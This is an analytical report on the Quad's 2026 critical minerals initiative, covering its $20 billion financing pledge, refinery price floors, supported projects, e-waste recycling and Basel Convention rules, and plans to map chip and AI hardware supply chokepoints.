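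Tungsten could become another exception because of its use in memory chips. Flash memory factories use a lot of tungsten hexafluoride because they have to fill many stacked layers with metal. Liu (2026) reported in September, in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*, that memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China are expanding quickly and need more of the gas while Chinese controls raise the price of tungsten. Liang (2026), in *AI memory boom turns WF6 squeeze into an opening for CXMT*, warned of possible disruption into 2027. If a chip factory had to slow down, its customers would probably call the result a memory shortage.

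Limits on minerals can also tighten faster than the other limits. Memory plants and power lines take years to build, so buyers can see those shortages coming and plan around them. Chinese officials can stop approving export licences in a day, and companies that depend on those exports then have only until their stocks run out to respond.

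## The Quad's 20-billion-dollar plan for mines and refineries

The Quad's main remedy for export restrictions is more mines and refineries outside China. These take years to build, while factories' stocks of restricted minerals last for months. In May 2026 the four governments announced up to $20 billion for the effort, but with so many qualifications that it is hard to tell how much of the money is new or whether it will reach the refineries that private lenders avoid.

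### From launch to framework

The Quad Critical Minerals Initiative had no published budget when the ministers launched it in Washington on 1 July 2025. They agreed to make supply chains more resilient, recover metals from electronic waste and encourage private investment, according to the IEA. China refines around 85% of Australia's lithium, according to InnovationAus' *Quad countries pledge cooperation on critical minerals to boost supply*, so Australian miners earn much of their income from the dependence that the initiative is meant to reduce.

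Almost eleven months later, on 26 May 2026, the ministers adopted a fuller plan in New Delhi. The plan, published in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Quad critical minerals initiative Framework* (2026), is only about 500 words long and covers investment, regulation and recycling.

| Subject | What the four governments wrote |
|---|---|
| Money | They "intend to mobilize up to $20 billion" in government and private support |
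| Projects | They will identify projects with a "Quad nexus" and support strategic ones "as appropriate" |
| Permits | They will share information on faster procedures, "where appropriate" |
| Foreign takeovers | They will develop or strengthen powers to review deals that threaten national security |
| Geology | They will cooperate on mapping and on assessing resources |
| Prices | They will consider "the feasibility of coordinated measures" against unfair trade practices |
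| Recycling | They will encourage investment and explore simpler customs procedures for scrap |

None of this is legally binding. Governments write "intend" and "aim" when they want to avoid an obligation, and the Quad members also promised "due regard for each partner's domestic policies and priorities", which lets any of them decline to take part in a project. They set no deadline and no share for each country. NDTV wrongly reported that the framework "commits the four nations" to mobilising the money.

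The Quad has not always kept even its firmer commitments. In July 2025 the ministers committed the group to a leaders' summit in India later that year, according to The Wire. The leaders eventually met in Manila in November 2026.

"Quad nexus" is a very broad term. It covers any project that is in a Quad country, is operated by a company based in one, or supplies a Quad market. An American-run mine in the United States that sells only to American customers has a Quad nexus, and so does a Brazilian refinery that exports to Japan. Projects must also fill a gap in the supply chain, but the ministers did not say which gaps matter most.

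The list of financial tools is more specific and includes loans, guarantees (promises to repay the lender if the borrower cannot), insurance, subsidies, equity (buying part of the company) and offtake agreements (a customer's commitment to buy future output). Export credit agencies and development finance institutions, which are state-backed investors in projects abroad, would provide some of this support.

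The clause on takeovers concerns who owns the mines. Australia already uses its powers to restrict ownership, and in 2024 its treasurer ordered several shareholders with links to China to sell their stakes in Northern Minerals, a company developing a heavy rare earth deposit. A Quad country without similar powers could subsidise a mine and then be unable to stop a Chinese investor from buying it.

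### Is the $20 billion new money?

Probably only some of the $20 billion is new government money. The ministers said it would come "through new and existing efforts", so they can count loans and investments they had already announced. They can also count private money. If a government guarantee of $200 million helps a company borrow $1 billion, officials could reasonably say they had mobilised the whole billion.

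Fitzgerald reports in *Quad members unveil $20bn critical minerals initiative* that the American government alone says it has already supported minerals projects with more than $30 billion, which exceeds the Quad's total. The American figure includes letters of interest, in which a government lender tells a company it would consider an application. The company still has to apply, and the lender can refuse.

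The United States also has Project Vault, a planned minerals stockpile with $10 billion from the US Export-Import Bank. If the Quad counts that money, it will have half of its $20 billion target before supporting any refineries.

The factsheet issued with the framework does not break down the $20 billion by country or name any minerals project, and the leaders did not mention the figure in Manila. Without a published list of projects, outsiders cannot tell whether the governments have reached the target, and the governments could announce that they had without spending anything new.

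The $20 billion would be useful if it were real. Australia's loan for one large rare earth refinery, Iluka Resources' plant, is A$1.65 billion (roughly $1.1 billion), so the full amount would pay for well over a dozen loans of that size.

### Why refineries struggle to borrow

A refinery has to repay its lenders for years after it opens, so they care less about today's price than about the worst price over the life of the loan. The price it needs is

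price needed = running cost per kilogram + (yearly loan payment ÷ yearly output)

Suppose a company borrows $350 million at 8% interest for ten years to build a plant that makes 5,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide a year. The loan payments are about $52 million a year, or $10.40 a kilogram. If running the plant costs $50 a kilogram, the company has to sell the oxide for at least $60.40 a kilogram to cover its costs.

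At $110 a kilogram, the plant earns $300 million a year before loan payments, almost six times the payments due. At $60, it earns $50 million, slightly less than the payments. A cautious bank will assume the price could drop to $60 or lower and refuse the loan, even if it expects a much higher average price.

A dominant producer can cause that drop. The IEA estimates a gap of roughly 50% in running costs, so a Chinese competitor to this plant might spend $33 a kilogram. It could sell at $45 and still cover its running costs, while the new plant would lose $5 on each kilogram before loan payments.

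Lowering prices also reduces the dominant producer's own revenue, but in a small market that loss is tolerable. At an assumed price of $500 a kilogram, the world's annual gallium output of about 900 tonnes would be worth $450 million, and halving the price for a year would cost the producers about $225 million in total. They may not need to cut prices at all, since lenders know that China has idle capacity.

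Prices can also collapse without anyone trying to ruin a competitor. A refinery that borrowed on the assumption that yttrium's price outside China would hold would be in serious financial trouble if Chinese officials started approving export licences again.

### How the MP Materials price floor works

In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to protect the Californian rare earth miner MP Materials from falling prices. For ten years the company is guaranteed at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth ingredient of strong magnets. When the market price is lower,

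government payment per kilogram = $110 − market price

At a market price of $60 a kilogram, about what the material cost when the two sides signed the deal, the government pays MP Materials $50 a kilogram, or $50 million on 1,000 tonnes. If the price falls to $40, the payment rises to $70, and the company still receives $110 in total. A competitor that cuts its price can therefore make the policy more expensive for American taxpayers, but it can't easily bankrupt MP Materials.

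Once the company's new magnet factory is running, the government also takes 30% of any amount above $110 a kilogram. At a market price of $150, it would receive $12 a kilogram.

With the same floor, the imaginary refinery above would earn its $300 million a year whatever the market did, so a bank could lend to it with much less risk. The bank would still face the risk of construction delays and technical failure, because the government pays only for material the company produces.

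The price floor has two weaknesses as a model for the Quad. The first is that the Defense Department negotiated the $110 price with one company, so it had no competing bids to test whether a lower guarantee would have been enough. Britain uses similar contracts for wind farms but makes developers bid against each other, which should bring the guaranteed price closer to their costs. That is harder in rare earths, where only a few companies could bid.

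The other weakness is that the price floor covers neodymium and praseodymium, for which China does not require export licences on their own, but not the metals Japan is short of, such as yttrium and dysprosium. Reuters reported in January 2026 that American officials had told other minerals companies not to expect the same guarantee.

A government can also enforce a minimum price with a tariff. In February 2026 JD Vance, the US vice president, proposed reference prices for minerals, with adjustable tariffs to stop imports from undercutting them. If imported metal costs $60 and the reference price is $110, the importer pays a $50 tariff. Manufacturers bear this cost instead of taxpayers. A magnet maker that pays $110 for its metal would struggle to compete with a Chinese one that pays $60, unless the government puts a tariff on magnets too.

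Coordination would matter because if the United States kept out cheap metal and Japan did not, American manufacturers would pay more than their Japanese competitors, and the cheap metal would go to Japan. The ministers used some of their weakest language for "price mechanisms", the tool that most directly addresses the lenders' problem. In the framework, they agreed only to consider whether such mechanisms are feasible.

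### Projects with government money

No mine or refinery appears to have received money publicly identified as coming from the Quad initiative. The member governments have supported several projects separately or in smaller groups. The projects in the table were all announced before the May 2026 framework.

| Project | Financial support | Planned output | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, United States | $400 million in shares and a $150 million loan from the Defense Department, plus the price floor | 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year in total | New magnet factory planned for 2028 |
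| Alcoa gallium plant, Western Australia | Up to $200 million from Australia, plus American and Japanese investment | 100 tonnes of gallium a year | Originally planned for the end of 2026 |
| Iluka refinery, Western Australia | A$1.65 billion loan from Australia | Up to 17,500 tonnes of rare earth oxides a year | Planned for 2027 |
| Arafura's Nolans mine and refinery, northern Australia | $100 million investment from Australia, on top of earlier loan offers | 4,440 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide a year | Around the end of the decade |
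| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | A$200 million from the Japanese state minerals agency JOGMEC and the trading house Sojitz | Up to 65% of the dysprosium and terbium from its Australian mine, for Japan | Dysprosium since May 2025 |
| Korea Zinc smelter, Tennessee | $7.4 billion in total, partly from the US government | Zinc and other metals, including gallium and germanium | Planned from 2029 |

The listed sums add up to around $9.5 billion, most of it from the Korea Zinc project. Adding Project Vault brings the total to almost $20 billion. The target might therefore require little new money, although the governments may not count the sums this way.

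Nobody has published a figure for the four countries' combined demand, so the planned output has to be compared with trade in each metal. Gallium looks the most promising. The Alcoa plant's 100 tonnes would be more than five times what American companies consumed in 2025, and about 63% of China's net exports in 2022. This one plant would seriously weaken China's control of the gallium supply. It would be attached to an existing alumina refinery, so it would need no new mine.

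Dysprosium supply is less certain. Japan was importing about 145 tonnes of dysprosium raw material a year before the 82% fall in early 2026. MP Materials plans to produce around 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year with the help of its government loan. That planned output exceeds Japan's normal imports of the raw material, but the company wants the metal for its own magnets, and the Defense Department has promised to buy everything the new magnet factory makes for ten years. Lynas is a more promising source for Japan, because JOGMEC and Sojitz secured a share of its output when they invested.

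The largest gap is in yttrium. In the first nine months of 2025, Japan bought Chinese yttrium oxide at an annual rate of nearly 1,200 tonnes. None of these deals focused mainly on yttrium, and most of the money has gone to magnet metals. Some of the refineries could separate yttrium from suitable ore, but a chip equipment supplier that needs coating powder in 2027 can't count on them.

### The export credit agencies' meeting in Tokyo

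The export credit agencies were due to meet on 18 November 2026, but by early December there appeared to be no public account of the outcome. It is therefore unclear whether they chose any projects or agreed to share the risk of a loan.

According to 日本時事新聞, the meeting was based on a 2024 memorandum. In it, Export Finance Australia, India's ECGC, Japan's NEXI and the US Export-Import Bank agreed to cooperate on subjects including supply chains, critical technologies, energy and infrastructure. In the two years since, the memorandum does not seem to have led to any mine or refinery financed by all four.

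ECGC and NEXI mainly provide insurance, while the American and Australian agencies can lend directly. JOGMEC, which invested in Lynas, did not sign the memorandum. A sensible deal might combine an Australian loan with Japanese insurance, but each agency would have to approve the project under its own rules, and most must show that it benefits domestic companies.

### Bilateral deals and the G20 coalition

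Each of the six pairs of Quad countries already has some kind of minerals agreement. Australia signed agreements with both India and Japan in 2022, and India and Japan signed one in August 2025. The United States reached agreements with Australia and Japan in October 2025 and with India on the day of the Quad framework.

The American deal with Australia is the most concrete. Each government promised to put at least $1 billion within six months into projects from a list worth $8.5 billion. That promise was firmer than anything in the Quad framework, which has no equivalent deadline. The gallium plant also has Japanese investors, which shows how a deal between two countries can grow to include a third.

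The agreement between India and the United States is meant to make both countries less vulnerable to single suppliers. Fitzgerald reports that it builds on the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE), an American-led group that aims to protect producers from predatory pricing. Hilotin (2026) writes in *Quad’s big critical minerals push* that the White House launched FORGE in February 2026 at a meeting with 54 countries and the European Union.

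The American-led coalition of G20 countries that Shalal reported on from Atlanta cannot work through the G20 itself, because the G20 decides by consensus and China is a member. It is not clear how the coalition would differ from FORGE, and the coalition does not seem to have published a membership list or any binding terms.

A larger coalition makes sense for minimum prices, because cheaper metal can be sold in fewer places when more buyers apply the same floor. The European Union and South Korea are important customers for magnets and chip materials, so a floor without them would leave large markets open to cheaper metal. But a larger group also includes more countries that would rather pay less, and countries such as Indonesia that restrict their own exports.

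The Quad is in an odd position because most of the money is in national programmes and two-country deals, and larger groups handle price policy. It could probably contribute most by matching an Australian mine or refinery with Japanese customers and American or Indian finance. The ministers took on that job when they agreed to identify projects, but they have not yet published a list.

### Will it arrive in time, and will the four stick together?

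The delays are the most serious problem. Australia first lent money for the Iluka refinery in 2022, and the plant is due to open in 2027. A new mine usually takes longer.

Donald Trump was more optimistic in Manila. Hilotin reports that he said the United States would catch up with China in rare earth production "within 10 months". To catch up in mining, American output would have to increase more than fivefold from its 2025 level, and the gap in refining is wider.

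Supporters of the plan can point to Lynas, which Japanese state money helped rescue after the 2010 dispute. It became the largest producer of separated rare earths outside China, and without it Japan would probably have been in a worse position in 2026. But Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium, one of the metals that matter most in the current dispute, until 2025, about fourteen years after the first Japanese loan.

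The four countries also want different things. Australia mainly sells minerals and benefits from high prices, while Japan mainly buys them. India wants to keep its rare earths for its own manufacturers, as its 2025 request to IREL showed, and the United States wants factories at home. These interests can be compatible in a single project, since a seller needs a customer and both need a lender. They are much harder to reconcile in a common price policy, because any price increase that helps an Australian refinery raises costs for a Japanese magnet maker.

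American tariffs have made cooperation harder. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50% over India's purchases of Russian oil, although the two governments agreed in February 2026 to reduce them to 18%. Washington had exempted many critical minerals from its broad tariffs, so the direct effect on the minerals trade was probably small. The tariffs did more damage to trust. An Indian company considering a twenty-year investment to supply American customers has to account for the risk that tariffs will rise again.

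Dhruva Jaishankar adds that the United States has also had disputes with Japan and Australia over defence spending and nuclear submarine technology. In May, the Stimson Center (2026) described "looming questions" about whether the Quad would continue and how effective it was. The Manila summit showed that the Quad would continue, at least for now.

The risk from Washington's separate negotiations with Beijing is harder to dismiss. Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026) noted that Trump made his announcements in Manila while his government was preparing for high-stakes talks with China. If those talks restored Chinese exports, American manufacturers would get cheaper minerals, but the lower prices would reduce new refineries' income. MP Materials has a price floor, but an Australian refinery that borrowed money expecting high prices may have no such protection,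 so a deal that benefits the United States could harm its partner.

Some of the support, however, is already fixed in long-term contracts. The MP Materials price floor is due to last until 2035, well beyond any two-month truce with China, and a government that has bought shares in a refinery has a reason to keep it in business. Even so, Bloomberg, as cited by Hilotin, reported that Trump's minerals deals faced growing pressure after the November midterm elections. Projects with only a letter of interest are much more exposed to that pressure than those with a signed contract.

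## Recovering minerals from waste and mapping chip supply risks

In Atlanta the Quad ministers backed two smaller measures that could in principle work sooner than new mines and refineries, which take years to build. The first is to recover minerals from waste, since old phones, servers and cables already contain refined metal. The second is to find weak points in the supply chains for chips and AI hardware before they cause a disruption.

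Recovering minerals from electronic waste was already a priority in the July 2025 fact sheet published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the Quad's leaders first promised to map semiconductor supply chains in September 2021. The ministers added some money for recycling and restarted the mapping.

The United States is contributing $10 million for facilities that recover critical minerals from waste in India and Southeast Asia. Jha reported that the ministers also welcomed private investment in collection networks, processing plants and refineries, and agreed to explore simpler border procedures for recyclable material. EconoTimes' *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (2026) reports that the recycling work is meant to reduce reliance on a single supplier. Neither account names a plant, a target metal or an opening date.

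### From a discarded server to metal

Recovering minerals from electronics starts with collecting the equipment. The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, and formal recyclers collected about 22% of it, according to the United Nations' *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*. Much of the rest sat in drawers, went to landfill or passed to informal workshops, some of which burn cables to recover copper and use acid to strip metals from circuit boards.

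At a formal plant, workers remove batteries and other hazardous parts by hand. They may also take out the circuit boards, which make up a few per cent of the weight but hold most of the gold. Machines shred the rest. Magnets then pull out the steel, electric currents push out the aluminium, and other equipment sorts the plastic.

The boards then go to a copper smelter. At around 1,200°C the copper melts and dissolves gold, silver and palladium. Gallium, tantalum and the rare earths bind to oxygen much more strongly than copper, so they end up as oxides in the slag, the glassy waste that floats on top. The smelter casts the copper into plates and passes a current through them in acid. Pure copper builds up on one side, while the gold and palladium fall to the bottom as a sludge, which refiners separate with chemicals.

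Losses at each stage multiply:

overall recovery = share collected × share kept in sorting × share recovered in refining

A good smelter recovers over 95% of the gold in a circuit board. But in a 2009 study of a German sorting plant, Perrine Chancerel and colleagues found that only about 26% of the gold and palladium ended up in streams from which it could be recovered. Shredding scattered the rest as dust and fragments among the steel and plastic. With the 22% collection rate, overall recovery is 0.22 × 0.26 × 0.95, or about 5%. Removing the boards by hand and keeping 90% of the gold would raise this to 19%, while even a perfect smelter would barely change it. Collection and dismantling are also the cheapest stages to set up, so they are probably the best use of a small grant.

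### Which metals come back

The table gives the UN Environment Programme resource panel's 2011 estimates of worldwide recycling rates for metal in discarded products of all kinds.

| Metal | Share of discarded metal recycled | What usually happens to it in electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Over 50% | Smelters recover nearly all that reaches them |
| Gold | Over 50%, but 10–15% from electronics | Dissolves in the copper, then recovered |
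| Palladium | Over 50%, but 5–10% from electronics | Dissolves in the copper, then recovered |
| Tungsten | 10–25%, largely from worn tools | Lost |
| Indium | Under 1% | Lost, except at a few specialised smelters |
| Gallium | Under 1% | Lost in slag |
| Germanium | Under 1% | Lost in slag and dust |
| Tantalum | Under 1% | Lost in slag |
| Rare earths | Under 1% | Lost in slag or with scrap steel |

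These estimates are old, but rare-earth recycling has hardly improved. The 2024 UN report found that recycled electronics met about 1% of rare-earth demand.

Price and concentration mostly explain which metals recyclers recover. Suppose a tonne of computer boards contains 200 kilograms of copper, 250 grams of gold, 100 grams of palladium and 10 grams of gallium. With copper at $10 a kilogram, gold at $120 a gram and palladium at $40 a gram, those three metals are worth $36,000. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, the gallium is worth $20, too little to justify adding a chemical process to recover it. Gallium is also more dilute in the boards than in bauxite, which alumina plants have to dissolve anyway.

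Most gallium and germanium recycling uses manufacturing scrap rather than discarded products. Crystal growers and lens makers lose a lot of metal as offcuts and grinding sludge, which is clean, concentrated and all in one place. The US Geological Survey has estimated that about 30% of the germanium used worldwide is recycled, and most of that comes from factory scrap. A Quad programme to recover these two metals would therefore do better to collect waste from wafer and optics plants than old phones.

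Rare earth magnets are a more realistic target in data centres, which retire large numbers of hard disks. Operators usually shred the disks to destroy the data, which makes recovery difficult because the brittle magnets break into powder that sticks to the steel. In 2025 Western Digital and Microsoft announced a pilot project that recovered rare earths from about 23 tonnes of shredded drives and other parts, with a yield of around 90%. The process dissolves the magnets in a copper salt solution instead of strong acid.

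Even so, the quantities are small. If recyclers collected 20 million drives a year with 15 grams of magnet in each, they would have 300 tonnes of magnets containing about 90 tonnes of rare earths. Nearly all of the rare earths would be neodymium and praseodymium, not the dysprosium and yttrium that Japan is short of.

Recyclers face the same price risk as new refineries, and yttrium recycling has already failed once. The Belgian chemical company Solvay began recovering yttrium and other rare earths from the powder in used fluorescent lamps in France in 2012, after China's earlier restrictions had driven up prices. Prices then fell, LEDs replaced the lamps, and Solvay stopped in 2016.

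### What $10 million buys

The German copper company Aurubis opened a recycling plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2025. It cost around $800 million and can process 180,000 tonnes of circuit boards, cables and other scrap a year, yielding about 70,000 tonnes of copper. At the same cost per tonne, $10 million would pay for about 2,250 tonnes of yearly capacity, while India alone generates over 4 million tonnes of electronic waste a year.

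A plant to recover the metals that smelters lose would also cost far more than this budget. Caremag, a French project backed by Japan's JOGMEC, costs about €216 million and is to recover dysprosium and terbium from old magnets and mine concentrate.

The American grant could still help if private companies added to it. In September 2025, India approved a recycling subsidy of ₹15 billion (roughly $170 million), which it expects to bring in a little over five times as much investment. At the same ratio, the $10 million grant would bring in about $53 million, enough for some 12,000 tonnes of capacity at the Augusta plant's cost per tonne. That would help a few towns but would not change any country's dependence on China. The money would achieve more if spent on collection centres and dismantling lines, which cost far less than smelters.

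More detailed plans may follow. The US State Department is a partner in workshops on how to carry out the minerals initiative, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Operationalising the Quad Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026). The final report is due in January 2027.

### Moving waste across borders

The main rules on shipping electronic waste between countries come from the Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty meant to stop rich countries from dumping hazardous waste on poor ones. Since January 2025 it has covered all electronic waste, hazardous or not. Before a shipment leaves, the exporting country must notify the importing country and any country on the route, and wait for written consent. Documents travel with the waste, and the exporting country must ensure the waste is returned if the deal cannot be completed. Consent can cover repeated shipments for up to a year, but getting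 it often takes months.

Quad governments could shorten this process without weakening it, for example by using electronic forms or approving reliable plants in advance. The biggest obstacle is harder to remove. The United States signed the Basel Convention but never ratified it, and members may not trade covered waste with a non-member unless they have a separate agreement that protects the environment about as well. The United States has such an arrangement with other OECD members, including Japan and Australia. India and the countries of Southeast Asia are not in the OECD, so faster paperwork alone would not let an Indian recycler import old American servers.

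India has plenty of its own waste, so simpler procedures would help it more with exporting the output of its dismantling plants than with importing waste. Japanese copper smelters already buy used circuit boards from abroad. Indian or Vietnamese workers could dismantle equipment by hand, the step that saves the most gold, and ship the boards to Japan. India would probably prefer to keep the refining and its better-paid jobs at home. The waste rules don't apply to recyclers that export refined metal as pure oxide, because it is a product.

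The paperwork is meant to keep electronic waste out of informal workshops, where lead and acid still poison workers. Thailand and Malaysia banned imports of electronic waste after years of receiving illegal shipments. The ministers promised to ease trade and to strengthen how countries carry out the existing rules. If they only eased trade, some of the waste would end up in those workshops.

### How to find a chokepoint

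The mapping plan has even less detail. The ministers said they would identify chokepoints in the supply of advanced chips and AI hardware, but neither Jha nor EconoTimes reports a budget, a deadline or a lead agency. Quad leaders left the plan out of their November release.

To map the yttrium coatings inside etching machines, officials would ask chipmakers which machines they use and how many spare parts they keep. The machine makers would name their coating firms, which would name their powder suppliers, and so on back to a refinery. At each step, officials would need the plant's location, output and stocks, and the time customers need to approve a replacement. If every company had 50 suppliers, three rounds of questions would produce up to 125,000 links. Nobody can check that many, so the governments would have to pick a few materials and parts.

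Georgetown University's ETO already publishes a guide to the supply chain for advanced chips, the *Supply Chain Explorer*. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. They compared countries' positions with 117 policy documents and found that governments tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, and miss materials, packaging and networking hardware. A Quad map that covered only AI processors and the factories that make them would have the same gaps.

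Outsiders lack information from inside companies, and governments have struggled to get it too. In September 2021, during the worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies for data on stocks, orders and customers. More than 150 responses showed that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5. But answering was voluntary, and TSMC and Samsung withheld details about individual customers. Chipmakers treat such details as trade secrets because a rival could use them to win orders or work out prices.

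A later American survey was limited by what companies didn't know as well as by what they wouldn't disclose. In 2024 the department asked companies about older types of chips, under a law that lets it compel answers. Nearly half could not tell whether their products contained chips made in Chinese factories, and compelling a company to answer doesn't help if it never asked its suppliers.

The Quad has no power to compel anyone, so each government would have to use its own laws and then decide what information it may share. Asking questions inside China is riskier. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained its local staff.

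### Measuring concentration

With the shares in hand, officials can calculate a concentration index. The usual one, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

If three suppliers have shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, the index is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815. A single supplier gives the maximum of 1, and ten equal ones give 0.1. Squaring the shares gives larger suppliers disproportionate weight. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, about 1.2 in this case. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18.

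The result depends on whose shares are added. For indium phosphide wafers, the table lists AXT and Sumitomo Electric at 40% each and JX Advanced Metals at 10%. It assumes that AXT makes all its wafers in China and that the remaining 10% comes from one Chinese company.

| Shares grouped by | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 0.34 |
| Country of headquarters | Japan 50%, United States 40%, China 10% | 0.42 |
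| Country of production | Japan 50%, China 50% | 0.50 |

Chinese officials can hold up half of the wafers, even though China looks like a minor supplier when companies are counted by headquarters. Liu and Turobov make the same distinction between headquarters and place of activity for whole countries. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

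In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of the company's chips, and Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico. The chips were simple and cheap, so a supply map limited to advanced processors would not have included them.

Averages across many products are even less informative. More than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers originates in China (Ruberry, 2026, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*). A factory could buy 95% of its supplies elsewhere and still have to stop production because it lacked one coating powder.

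A high index also doesn't prove that supply is at risk. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that pattern chips with extreme ultraviolet light, so the index is 1, yet the Netherlands is unlikely to cut off Japan or the United States. Officials would have to combine the index with information on stocks and substitutes, and with a judgement about who might restrict exports. The four governments are least likely to agree on that judgement.

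### Sharing a warning

Buyers need to be warned of a shortage early enough to act, but a public warning can cause the panic buying it was meant to prevent. If the Quad announced that tungsten gas would run short in three months, memory-chip makers would immediately order extra. A private warning would give its recipients an advantage over their competitors, and the governments would have to choose who received it.

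In 2021 the Quad launched an initiative to map chip capacity and identify vulnerabilities, and in 2024 the four governments completed a memorandum on a contingency network for semiconductor supply chains. Neither seems to have produced a published map or a public warning. Despite this earlier work, the Korean newspaper Financial News described chip supply chains as a new area of cooperation in its report on Atlanta.

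A map might not have helped much with yttrium, because China's notices were public and customs figures showed the fall in exports to Japan within months. Japanese companies mostly lacked another supplier. Mapping is more useful further down the supply chain, where a chipmaker may not know that two of its suppliers depend on the same small plant.

### Pax Silica

The Quad is poorly placed to map the AI hardware supply chain on its own because three major producers are not members. Taiwan makes most AI processors, South Korea makes most of the memory used with them, and the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that pattern chips.

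Pax Silica covers more of the supply chain. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a declaration that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia also signed. The Netherlands attended the launch, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. India joined in February, by which point all four Quad members had signed on. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Quad Targets China,' Direct Hit on South China Sea Dispute*, the Quad presented Pax Silica in May as a core pillar of economic security. The ministers mentioned it again in Atlanta.

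In the declaration, which the Lithuanian government has published, the signatories mostly promise to coordinate. They offer "shared efforts on investment security practices, infrastructure, and incentives", which in practice means screening foreign takeovers, building infrastructure together and subsidising it. They also encourage partnerships across the whole supply chain, from minerals refining to AI models. None of this obliges a signatory to supply another in a shortage or to hand over company data.

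It would make sense for the Quad to trace minerals and basic materials, where Australia and Japan know the most, and for Pax Silica to trace chips and servers. The governments have not said whether they plan to do this. If they don't divide the work, a wafer maker with customers in both Japan and South Korea could get two questionnaires about the same wafers and would have reason not to answer either fully.
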